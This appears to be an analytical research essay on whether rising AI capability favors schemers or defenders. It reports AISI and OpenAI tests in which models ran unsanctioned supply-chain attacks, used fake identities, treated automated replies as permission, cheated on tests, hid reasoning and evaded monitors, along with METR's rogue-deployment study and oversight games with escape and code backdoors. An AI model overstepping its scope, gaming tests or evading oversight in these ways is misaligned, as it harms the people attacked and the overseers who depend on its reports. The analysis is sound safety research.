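In September 2026, AISI published results from testing three successive OpenAI models in a simulation. It tested the newest, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release and with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%.

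Part of the apparent steep rise in scheming could be due to greater skill, because a completed attack takes both the willingness to try and the skill to succeed. Suppose Sol had tried in 40% of runs and succeeded in 15% of its attempts, while Astra had tried in only 30% of runs but succeeded in 95% of its attempts. Completed attacks would have risen from 6% of runs to about 29%, even though the willingness to attack fell. These numbers are invented, and such an extreme case is unlikely because AISI found that unsanctioned activity in general was more frequent.

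Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and sometimes took that as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. A schemer trying to look trustworthy would be unlikely to announce an attack first. Although Astra also created fake identities to deceive software developers during its attacks, its behavior looks more like that of an agent going too far to finish a job than one biding its time.

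OpenAI's own tests of the same two models gave the opposite result. In Astra's system card, which describes its safety testing, OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, quotes an OpenAI comparison in which Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The direction of the trend between the two models therefore depends on the test. One possible explanation is that Astra learned to respect limits in the kinds of situation that OpenAI trained and tested for, but still oversteps them in long autonomous tasks where overstepping gets results.

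Across a wider range of models, AISI found no clear trend. Every model it checked for cheating on its hacking tests tried to cheat at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI considers these figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. It thinks that training techniques, including those meant to make models behave well, substantially influence the rate, alongside raw capability.

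If so, training technique is another common cause. Developers who train their models more carefully may also guard them more carefully, so scheming and weak defenses would tend to coincide even among AIs of equal capability. This would add a positive amount to the within-level part of the covariance, which a plot of scheming against capability alone would not show.

Greater capability can also make a model more dangerous even as its behavior improves. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a later AISI test, GPT-6 Astra took control of a hardened simulated company network in every run it completed, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If a model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but does five times as much damage each time, its expected harm is two and a half times as high, even though its developer could truthfully call it better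 aligned.

In a chain estimate, a change in how often a model misbehaves is imperfect evidence about the scheming curve, while a change in how much harm it could do belongs to the failure curve. Someone who hears that a new model is riskier and raises the probability of scheming may be counting the model's greater power twice, once in each factor.

### Whether these tests measure scheming

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI doubt that research of this kind has shown scheming at all. They compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace raised another chimpanzee, Nim, and at first hoped to talk with him. But when Terrace recorded and counted everything Nim signed, he found that trainers had been unconsciously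 prompting the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers studying AI scheming report striking anecdotes, often lack control conditions, describe models in terms that assume human motives, and don't say which more ordinary explanation they are ruling out. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told the model in its prompt to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. When the model then learned that its developers wanted something else, it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism to keep pursuing its original goal. This could be interpreted as scheming or as following the prompt's instructions.

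In one of the games in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025), the prompt told the model that insecure code had infected it and that it was now misaligned. Another AI would decide whether to deploy or terminate the model, which could confess or deceive. All four models chose to deceive every time, even when the instructions left the decision to them. The ordinary explanation is that the models played the part the prompt gave them. Because every model scored 100%, the result can't show whether more capable models are more inclined to deceive.

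SchemeArena partly answers the complaint about controls by removing the goal, threats and hints one at a time. Most of the scheming it measured turned out to come from the goal written into the prompt, which somewhat supports Summerfield and colleagues. The 22% to 32% that remains without a prompt depends on the questionable judge.

Behavior outside staged scenarios is better evidence. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, during a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations without being prompted to play a villain. The conditions were unusually permissive, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. The report is about agents exceeding their limits, and it doesn't establish that any of them was waiting for a chance to gain power. AISI also doesn't infer motives from its results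 on cheating, a word it uses without assuming an intent to deceive.

Tests in which an AI deceives people are useful warnings even if the AI is only playing a deceptive character, because defenders have to deal with the deception either way. But the tests are poor evidence of how the likelihood of scheming changes with capability. An AI that misbehaves because of a prompt may never misbehave without one, and an AI that truly schemes has a strong reason to behave well in a test.

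A model may act differently once it notices signs of a simulation, a related problem that AISI names as the main limitation of its Astra results. This effect could grow with capability. Suppose 10% of weaker AIs and 30% of stronger ones scheme, and that a test catches 80% of the weaker schemers but only 20% of the stronger ones. Researchers would measure rates of 8% and 6%, a slight decline, although the true rate had tripled.

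## What rising capability gives schemers and defenders

To do serious harm, a schemer has to avoid detection, get into important systems, and then hold off the people who try to stop it. These tasks take different skills, so an AI that can fool its monitors may still be unable to stop people from shutting down its servers once they detect it.

Stronger AI helps defenders only if they pay to use it, while a schemer's gains don't depend on anyone's budget in the same way.

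### Evading detection

Researchers call an AI's ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that it grew in OpenAI's o3 during one stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's skills. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was probably being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. This stretch included no alignment tests, so o3 didn't learn to spot them by practicing on them. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so o3 wasn't raising the suspicion everywhere.

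On both kinds of test, the model reasoned more and more about how someone might be grading or watching it, a broader habit that the two researchers call metagaming. In one test, the instructions forbade using code for calculations. The model considered using it anyway, then decided against it because whoever was monitoring would see. It followed the rule in this case, but it might not when it thinks no one is looking.

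So far, this awareness hasn't made o3 much better at passing alignment tests. In many of them, it misbehaved at least as often at the end of the training period as at the start. After later training by OpenAI, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of cases in a test of whether the model would falsify records, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to keep its suspicions out of its written reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on a way to tell which happened.

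Researchers disagree about how closely evaluation awareness follows model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights, and reports that awareness rises with size along a smooth curve that could be used to forecast it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that size has only a weak effect. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a tenfold increase in size adds about 0.07, while training a model to follow instructions adds between 0.05 and 0.17. The best model scored 0.714, below a human baseline of 0.819.

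The two papers measured awareness differently, and neither covers the largest commercial models. But the o3 result suggests that training matters a lot, as does a comparison of two versions of the same 32-billion-weight model in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026). The versions differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, and the later one voiced awareness of being tested roughly twice as often.

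Developers can also look for scheming in an AI's written reasoning, but this may be getting harder. GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating there, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

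These results show how well Astra can hide when asked to, but they are weak evidence about whether it would hide without being asked. OpenAI's other evidence on that question is encouraging. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. However, if the flags depend partly on reading the model's reasoning, better concealment would also reduce them. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI saying that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

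### Gaining access

A schemer can do some damage with the access its developers have given it. Redwood Research mentions slowly weakening a company's computer security and carefully sabotaging its safety research, both of which an AI could do while appearing to do its job. It would probably need to break into other systems to do anything more ambitious.

AISI tests this ability on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview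 succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also took over a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had failed. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

Both networks were easy targets in some ways. They were small, nobody was defending them, and the model started with a foothold inside and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra beat AISI's hardened network, so better security may not delay successful attacks for long.

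AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its longest tasks have become too easy for them.

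Escaping a developer's control takes more than hacking. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, studied the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concludes that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a priority.

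METR found the agents much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent than at engineering. Hard tasks often led them to deceive people or exceed their authority, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power.

The monitoring systems varied in quality. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR expects current models to find this kind of sabotage very hard, because they have to do their difficult thinking in writing. This protection depends on written reasoning remaining informative, and OpenAI has since reported that Astra's is less so. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments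 to become much more plausible within months.

### Overpowering people and institutions

An AI that escapes still has to keep running, acquire resources and beat the people who want it gone. Redwood Research thinks this would be hard even if a developer were completely reckless and escape were easy.

This stage has the least evidence. METR's finding that agents couldn't withstand a determined shutdown is relevant, but it concerns a company cleaning up its own computers. Nobody can run a realistic test of whether an AI could defeat several governments acting together, and a model's score on a simulated network is weak evidence of whether it could.

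The chances of passing each stage multiply, so the hardest stage can keep the total low for a long time. As an invented example, suppose an AI has a 60% chance of avoiding detection, then a 50% chance of getting the access it needs, then a 1% chance of overpowering everyone who responds. Its chance of getting through all three is 0.3%. If the last chance rises to 20% and the others stay the same, the total becomes 6%. People could therefore see AIs get better at hacking and hiding for years without much change in the risk of takeover, and then see the risk climb quickly.

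### What people hand over

Some of a schemer's extra power would come from its developers. Redwood Research points out that today's AIs have few chances to cause disasters, because they aren't good enough to be worth using in high-stakes settings and people usually check their work. More capable AIs will probably run with little supervision, in huge numbers and with much broader permissions, because that will be very productive. For example, an AI that administers a company's security would already have access that an outside attacker would have to break in to get.

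There are already signs of this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 47% of software developers use AI tools every day and that AI generates half of the new code at Google.

Unlike hacking skill, permissions are a choice. A developer could build a highly capable model and let it do very little, but that would give up most of the model's value, and competitors might not restrict their own models. So when permissions rise with capability, they make the failure curve steeper, and how much steeper depends on commercial pressure as well as on the AI.

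Redwood Research has roughly estimated the combined danger from misalignment, skill and permissions. It expresses each estimate as an equally bad chance of an AI takeover.

| What the AIs can do | Risk if "basically unmitigated" |
|---|---|
| Make AI research three times as fast | 0.25% |
| Make AI research ten times as fast | 5% |
| Fully automate AI research, so that people add little | 25% |

"Basically unmitigated" means that the company makes no special effort against hidden, egregious misalignment but still takes any measures that are useful for other reasons. It might limit what agents can delete so that they don't accidentally wipe customers' data. The numbers therefore leave out most of the defenses discussed here, including AIs deployed to catch schemers, and can't show whether those defenses would keep up with rising capability.

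Redwood Research estimates that, without defenses, the risk rises a hundredfold from the first row to the last. A rising chance of scheming could explain all of that only if the chance started at 1% or less. Suppose, for illustration, that it rises from 5% to 40%. The risk from an AI that does scheme would then have to rise from 5% to about 63%, so most of the hundredfold increase would come from what schemers can do. Redwood Research calls its estimates very uncertain.

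### The oversight gap

More capable AI changes both how much checking defenders can do and how much they need to do. Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight people achieve the "oversight gap". They developed the idea for AI research, where companies are handing more and more of the work to AI. They define oversight of this research as understanding it and using that understanding to control what comes out, for example by reviewing code for errors.

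Several things could narrow the gap. If AIs write the code and run the experiments, researchers have more time for review. AI agents also leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them constantly, which employees would never accept. Better AI could make automated oversight tools better or cheaper. If AIs make fewer mistakes than people, their work needs less checking.

Most of these have a counterpart that could widen it. Researchers might spend the time they save on making AI more capable, or the company might employ fewer of them. Those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work themselves, and stop noticing errors. Logs help only if someone can follow them, which could get difficult if AIs use unfamiliar mathematics. Automated researchers also produce far more code, experiments and decisions than people do, and if progress speeds up, each decision matters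 more. For example, training the next model could lead to a much larger jump in capability than it does today.

An AI making fewer mistakes is less reassuring if it might be scheming, because reviewers who find nothing wrong for a year are likely to start skimming.

Chan and colleagues compare AI tools to high-level programming languages, which let people build much more complicated software without writing every machine instruction. The programs still do roughly what the programmers intended, because compilers are reliable. The comparison fits an aligned AI fairly well. It fits a scheming AI less well, because compilers rarely have bugs and don't hide them on purpose.

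More decisions can escape proper review even as oversight improves. Suppose a company makes 100 decisions a week that need review, and its staff properly review 90. With AI, it makes 1,000 such decisions a week and properly reviews 950. The share reviewed has risen from 90% to 95%, but the number missed has risen from 10 to 50, so a schemer waiting for one good opportunity has five times as many to choose from. The company would still be better off if it could ensure that all 50 were trivial, so the risk depends heavily on whether reviewers can tell which decisions are dangerous.

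The best available overview of which way the gap is moving is probably *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that AISI published in May 2026. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that current oversight methods largely work on current AIs but rely on features of those AIs that may not last, such as reasoning in text and a limited ability to game tests. Replacements for these methods are not mature yet.

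The report describes more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. The interviewees disagreed about how likely some of the most important ones are. For example, they disagreed about whether AIs that reason internally will replace those that reason in text, and whether watching what an AI does would be enough if nobody could read its reasoning.

### AI that repairs other AIs

The most direct evidence that AI can strengthen defenses comes from alignment research. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, power-seeking, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods and sharing the results. They could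 see how well each method worked from its score on public tests.

The agents made progress on all ten problems, and the best-scoring method for each also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score on deception and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers.

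The human figure comes from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to propose a method. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might also have done better. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising ideas for people to refine at low cost, not as a direct comparison. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

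A smaller experiment came closer to the case that matters for defense, in which an existing AI helps align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behavior, compared with 72% for the released version. Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, so the result is little evidence about aligning a much stronger successor.

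The implications for scheming are less clear. The agents succeeded because they could measure whether a fix worked, but with a schemer, a method could raise the score without changing the AI's aims. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the larger models more aware of being tested, which helps if that awareness can be detected. They also warn that harder failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, which would make each test of a possible fix take far longer. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because capability results are easier to measure. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about safety research generally, and add that AIs that hide their misbehavior would make progress harder to judge.

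A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed, mostly by re-running the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the cheating produced a winning result. That record is good enough for this kind of work, but it doesn't show whether a company could trust such agents with problems that have no clear score.

### AI for cyber defense

AISI reports that cyber defenders have also made significant advances in using recent models to find security flaws. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on how to do this.

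The evidence on defense is weaker than the evidence on attack. AISI measured how far models got through a simulated attack, but for defense it relies on what defenders have told it. Its first two networks also had no human or AI defenders, so the tests couldn't measure how much an AI defender would help. AISI plans to test models on networks with active monitoring and people or systems that respond during the attack.

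Defenders may temporarily have better access to capable AI than attackers do. Developers restrict who can use their models' strongest hacking abilities, and AISI expects those abilities to spread over time. Until then, a bank or hospital with access could search its systems for flaws before most criminals can. But restricting access protects less against a scheming AI, because the schemer may be the restricted model itself. It is unsettled whether attackers or defenders gain more when both have equally capable AI.

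### From available defenses to real ones

Chan and colleagues separate oversight capacity from oversight achieved. Capacity includes the expertise, staff and monitoring tools that could be used. An organization may have plenty of capacity and still not use it, because of expense or negligence. The failure curve depends on the defenses in place, so an estimate based on what the best AI could do for defenders will probably be too low.

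Organizations are slow to adopt even good tools. When AISI reported on Mythos Preview's hacking, it advised organizations to install security updates, control who has access to what, and keep thorough logs. This is old advice, and the fact that AISI has to keep giving it suggests that many organizations haven't followed it.

AI alone can't speed up some parts of defense much. Suppose a company used to take 30 days to find a flaw in its software and 60 days to fix it everywhere, because it had to test the fix and schedule the downtime. If AI cuts the search to one day, the search is thirty times faster, but the company's exposure falls by only about a third, from 90 days to 61. An attacker who finds the flaw with a similar AI doesn't have to schedule any downtime. The balance would improve for defenders if AI could also write and test the fixes, but somebody would have to approve them, and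 many companies would be nervous about letting an AI change critical systems unsupervised.

Governments tend to be even slower. Chan and colleagues note that it already takes years to understand a new technology's effects and respond sensibly, and that faster AI progress could leave institutions less prepared or lead them to make hasty, badly designed rules. Faster progress could also get their attention, and better forecasting tools might help them adapt.

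Defenses also depend on how much a company is willing to spend on them. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra outside the company that involves tools, such as browsing or running code, and says that this has a "significant compute cost". Computing power used for monitoring can't serve customers or train the next model. OpenAI accepted this tradeoff after Astra reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework, but a company with less money or a less alarming model might not.

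Defenses can also reduce performance. In the study by Chen and colleagues, models became worse at following detailed instructions after each of the ten fixes, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five cases. The study's check for lost ability did not flag these declines because it had too few test questions to detect drops of that size. The losses may be partly noise, but a company choosing between a slightly more honest model and a noticeably more obedient one would be tempted to choose obedience.

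A company may also overestimate its defenses. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behavior it missed. Taylor and colleagues found that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some oversight could disappear unnoticed.

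All of these delays matter more when AI improves quickly. If capability reaches a given level after five years of gradual progress, companies will have had time to install monitors, repair old software and settle budgets. If it gets there in one year, defenders could have equally good AI but would be using much less of it. The height of the failure curve therefore depends on how fast AI reached a given capability level as well as on the level itself, and forecasters who draw the curve have to specify both.

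## Whether equal gains in capability favor attack or defense

Defenders often get less from stronger AI than they could, because they adopt it slowly or spend too little on it. But even if every improvement in AI reached a schemer and its defenders equally and at the same time, the failure curve could rise or fall, because an improvement may help one side more than the other.

Scholars of war study a similar question, the offense-defense balance, or how the resources needed to attack successfully compare with those needed to defend. They have mostly discussed how new weapons change this balance. For example, machine guns and barbed wire favored defenders in the First World War.

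### When both sides scale up

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance can also shift when both sides invest more in the same kind of conflict. They model a ground invasion and a search for software security flaws, and in both models growing investment by both sides favors the attacker at first and the defender later.

In the software model, the attacker wants "zero days", flaws that the defender hasn't found. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. Each flaw that the attacker finds has a chance of (N − D) / N of having escaped the defender, so the expected number of zero days is

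A × (N − D) / N

Here are the results for a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Zero days, if the defender finds as many | Zero days, if the defender finds twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 25 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 75 | 18.8 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides search only a small part of the system, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. As both search more thoroughly, the defender misses fewer flaws. A defender who searches twice as hard as the attacker sees this benefit sooner, and the attacker's peak number of usable flaws is half as high.

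Invasions work similarly. The defender has to spread its army along the whole border, while the attacker can gather its forces at a few points. Suppose the border has ten crossing points, each has room for one unit of troops, and attackers need to outnumber defenders two to one to break through. If both armies have one unit, 0.8 units of attackers get through. If both have two or three, 1.2 get through. If both have five, the defender can put half a unit at every point and nobody gets through.

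Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. First, full defensive coverage of a point stops an attack there. Second, a defender who invests enough can fully cover every point. Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap. Fourth, the attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

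Garfinkel and Dafoe interpret better tools for finding flaws, including AI, as an increase in both sides' investment. On this view, AI should help attackers until the tools can find most of a system's flaws faster than programmers add new ones. They consider the short-term effect ambiguous, though, because highly optimized tools may find the same flaws. If a bank and a criminal use similar AIs and the bank uses its AI first, it can fix the flaws that the criminal would have found.

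The number of zero days is an imperfect guide to the failure curve, which shows how likely an attack is to succeed at all. Suppose an attack needs one zero day. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has a 1% chance of having missed the one that the defender missed, so the defense fails 99% of the time. The defense is at least that likely to fail from the first flaw found until the defender finds the last one. If an attack needs four zero days, as many as the Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility used, it becomes impossible once the defender has found 97 flaws. The danger may therefore last much longer than the average number of zero days suggests, especially for software that nobody can search completely.

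Some conflicts may never reach the stage that favors defenders. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and interceptors work 80% of the time, two missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. Growth on both sides keeps favoring the attacker unless the ship can fill the sky with interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt it can, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

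An AI monitor that misses a fixed share of sabotage attempts will miss more of them as AIs do more work, just as a ship's defenses let more missiles through when more are fired. But a company that catches an AI sabotaging its code can shut the AI down, while a ship that shoots down one missile still has to face the next. If a monitor catches only 10% of attempts and the first catch ends the campaign, the chance that 50 attempts all go unnoticed is about 0.5%, so more activity favors the defender. This depends on the company responding properly. If it treats the incident as a bug and keeps running the AI, it may face further attempts, as the ship does.

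It is also unclear whether defenders can fully cover everything a schemer might attack. A company can monitor all of an AI's actions on its own computers, though this takes resources. Full protection against persuasion is harder to define, since nobody can list all the arguments that might work on an employee. Garfinkel and Dafoe also hold the nature of the conflict fixed, whereas much stronger AI could invent new kinds of attack, each with its own gaps for defenders to fill.

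If the failure curve does rise and then fall, the models don't specify the level of capability at which it starts to fall. Whether failure correlates positively or negatively with scheming can depend on that level.

### Scoring overseers and the AIs they oversee

A more direct approach is to have AIs play both sides and see which side gains more from being smarter. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) does this for scalable oversight, in which weaker AIs supervise stronger ones. In each of its games, an overseer tries to stop another AI from getting away with misbehavior.

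They score the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has a score of G and the overseen AI has a score of H, then

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 76% when the overseer leads by 200 points, and 91% when it leads by 400.

Each model gets one score as an overseer and another as the overseen AI, because it may be better in one role. Engels and colleagues compare both with the model's general ability, which they take from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expect a score in a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play properly, then rise in a straight line, then flatten again once it plays as well as anyone can:

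score = low plateau, if ability is below g₁
score = low plateau + slope × (ability − g₁), if ability is between g₁ and g₂
score = high plateau, if ability is above g₂

The slope is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability. To check this pattern, the researchers had language models write programs to play a simple game in which two players take turns counting up by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. The weakest models did badly, the middling ones improved with ability, and the best all played perfectly. Some of the weaker models didn't fit the pattern, perhaps because Chatbot Arena scores reflect what people like as well as how able a model is.

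### What an equal gain does

When both sides gain the same amount of general ability, the effect on the overseer's chance of winning depends on each side's slope, which is the number of points it gains in the game per point of general ability. Suppose an overseer starts 200 points ahead in the game, so it wins 76% of the time, and both sides then gain 400 points of general ability. If the overseer's slope is 0.5 and the other AI's is 1, the overseer gains 200 points in the game and the other AI gains 400. This erases the lead, and the overseer wins 50% of the time. If the slopes are swapped, the lead grows to 400 points and the overseer wins 91% of the time.

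The plateaus can also reverse a trend. The last column below uses a slope of 0.5 for the overseer and 1 for the other AI, but the other AI reaches its high plateau after gaining 200 points of general ability.

| General ability gained by both | Overseer wins, slopes 0.5 and 1 | Overseer wins, slopes 1 and 0.5 | Overseer wins, slopes 0.5 and 1, other AI reaches plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
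| 200 | 64% | 85% | 64% |
| 400 | 50% | 91% | 76% |
| 800 | 24% | 97% | 91% |

In the last column, the chance that oversight fails rises from 24% to 36% and then falls to 9%. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same rise and fall, but for a different reason. Here it happens because the attacker stops improving before the overseer does. If the overseer stopped first, its odds would get worse until the attacker stopped too.

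### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues ran four games, with models that were available by early 2025.

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out through discussion which other player is secretly against them. The villagers are the overseers.
- In Debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who is the overseer, decides which is right.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to prevent it. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the AI got out.
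- In Backdoor Code, an AI plants a hidden fault in a program, and the overseer has to say whether there is one.

The overseer had the steeper slope in every game except Backdoor Code.

| Game | Overseer's score as ability rises | Overseen AI's score as ability rises | Success of nested oversight across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises faster | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | rises | roughly flat | 51.7% |
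| Wargames | rises | mostly flat | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code | rises slightly | rises steeply | 10.0% |

In Debate, judges improved with ability on three of the four sets of questions, but on the fourth neither side improved much.

In Backdoor Code, more capable overseen AIs were better at producing a working fault, but once they had one, they were no better at getting it past the overseer. The steep slope therefore reflects programming skill more than skill at concealment, and it might flatten once models can reliably produce a working fault. Overseers also started well ahead in this game. Even the strongest attackers won barely more than half the time against the weakest overseers.

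The flat slope in Wargames is hard to interpret. Models of all abilities used roughly the same strategies, which may be why the stronger ones didn't win more. But the models only had to describe their plans, and a narrator decided what happened. Ability could matter much more if they had to carry out those plans.

### Oversight in several steps

In nested oversight, the subject of the last column, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee the next. Using each generation of AI to train the next relies on the same kind of handover. Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step and look for the number of steps that gives the highest product.

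Suppose both slopes are 1 and an overseer has a 400-point lead over an AI with the same general ability. If it directly supervises an AI that is 400 points more capable, it has no lead and wins 50% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them gives a 200-point lead at each of two steps, so each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the overall chance of success falls back to 52% because there are more steps that can fail. If the overseer has no lead over an equally able AI, splitting the job lowers the chance of success from 9% in one step to 6% in two.

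The percentages in the table are the best that Engels and colleagues could find for each of the four games, and they fall further as the gap grows. A steeper slope for overseers isn't enough to make oversight work. In Wargames, overseers gain more from ability than the overseen AI does, but nested oversight works less than 10% of the time because the AI escapes so often to begin with. The slopes determine whether the overseers' odds rise or fall as both sides improve, while the starting scores determine how good those odds are at the outset.

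Even the best of these numbers would be alarming in practice. Engels and colleagues compare them with the American safety standard for aircraft, which requires fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours. An overseer would need a lead of about 1,200 points just to win 99.9% of the time.

### How far to trust the games

The general abilities of the tested models ranged from 1103 to 1377 on the Chatbot Arena scale, a spread of 274 points, so the success rates at a gap of 400 points rely on extending the fitted lines well beyond the data. The researchers also assumed that neither side reaches a plateau, although their counting game showed that one side can.

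The games are much simpler than overseeing a real company's AIs. The planted faults were often obvious to people, and each program was a single file. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, and they note that this may understate what a truly hostile AI could do. They also tested only single steps of oversight and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent, but a mistake at one step could make a mistake at the next more likely. The overseer also improves along with the AI it oversees, which might not happen if developers can't trust their strongest models.

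Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the four games with newer models. This is a serious gap, because the models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones Engels and colleagues tested, and one or both sides may have plateaued since. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studies a related question, how the effort of correcting a model's behavior changes with the model's size, using eight sizes of one family of open models and seven of another. But one experiment uses the same attacker for every size and the other uses the same scoring method, so the paper can't show what happens when both sides improve.

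I therefore put little weight on the exact slopes, but the games do show that equal gains can favor either side, depending on the task. Ability helped the overseer much more in judging an argument than in finding a fault in a program, though both are oversight.

### Copying the attacker's strategy

Some writers have tried to answer the question in general rather than task by task. Paul Christiano (2019) discusses the most optimistic argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. In some two-player games, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead. Christiano applies a similar idea to AI. If aligned AIs are as capable as unaligned ones, people can use them to follow whatever strategy an unaligned AI would use to gain influence.

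Christiano imagines a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control the other 99%. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, he supposes that people divide into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the unaligned AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people should keep about 99% of the total. If this is right, equal gains in capability favor neither side, and the outcome depends on who started with more.

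However, the 99% is an average. It could mean that the AI always gets 1% of everything, or that it has a 1% chance of getting everything. The difference matters to anyone worried about catastrophe, because only the second involves a serious failure of defense.

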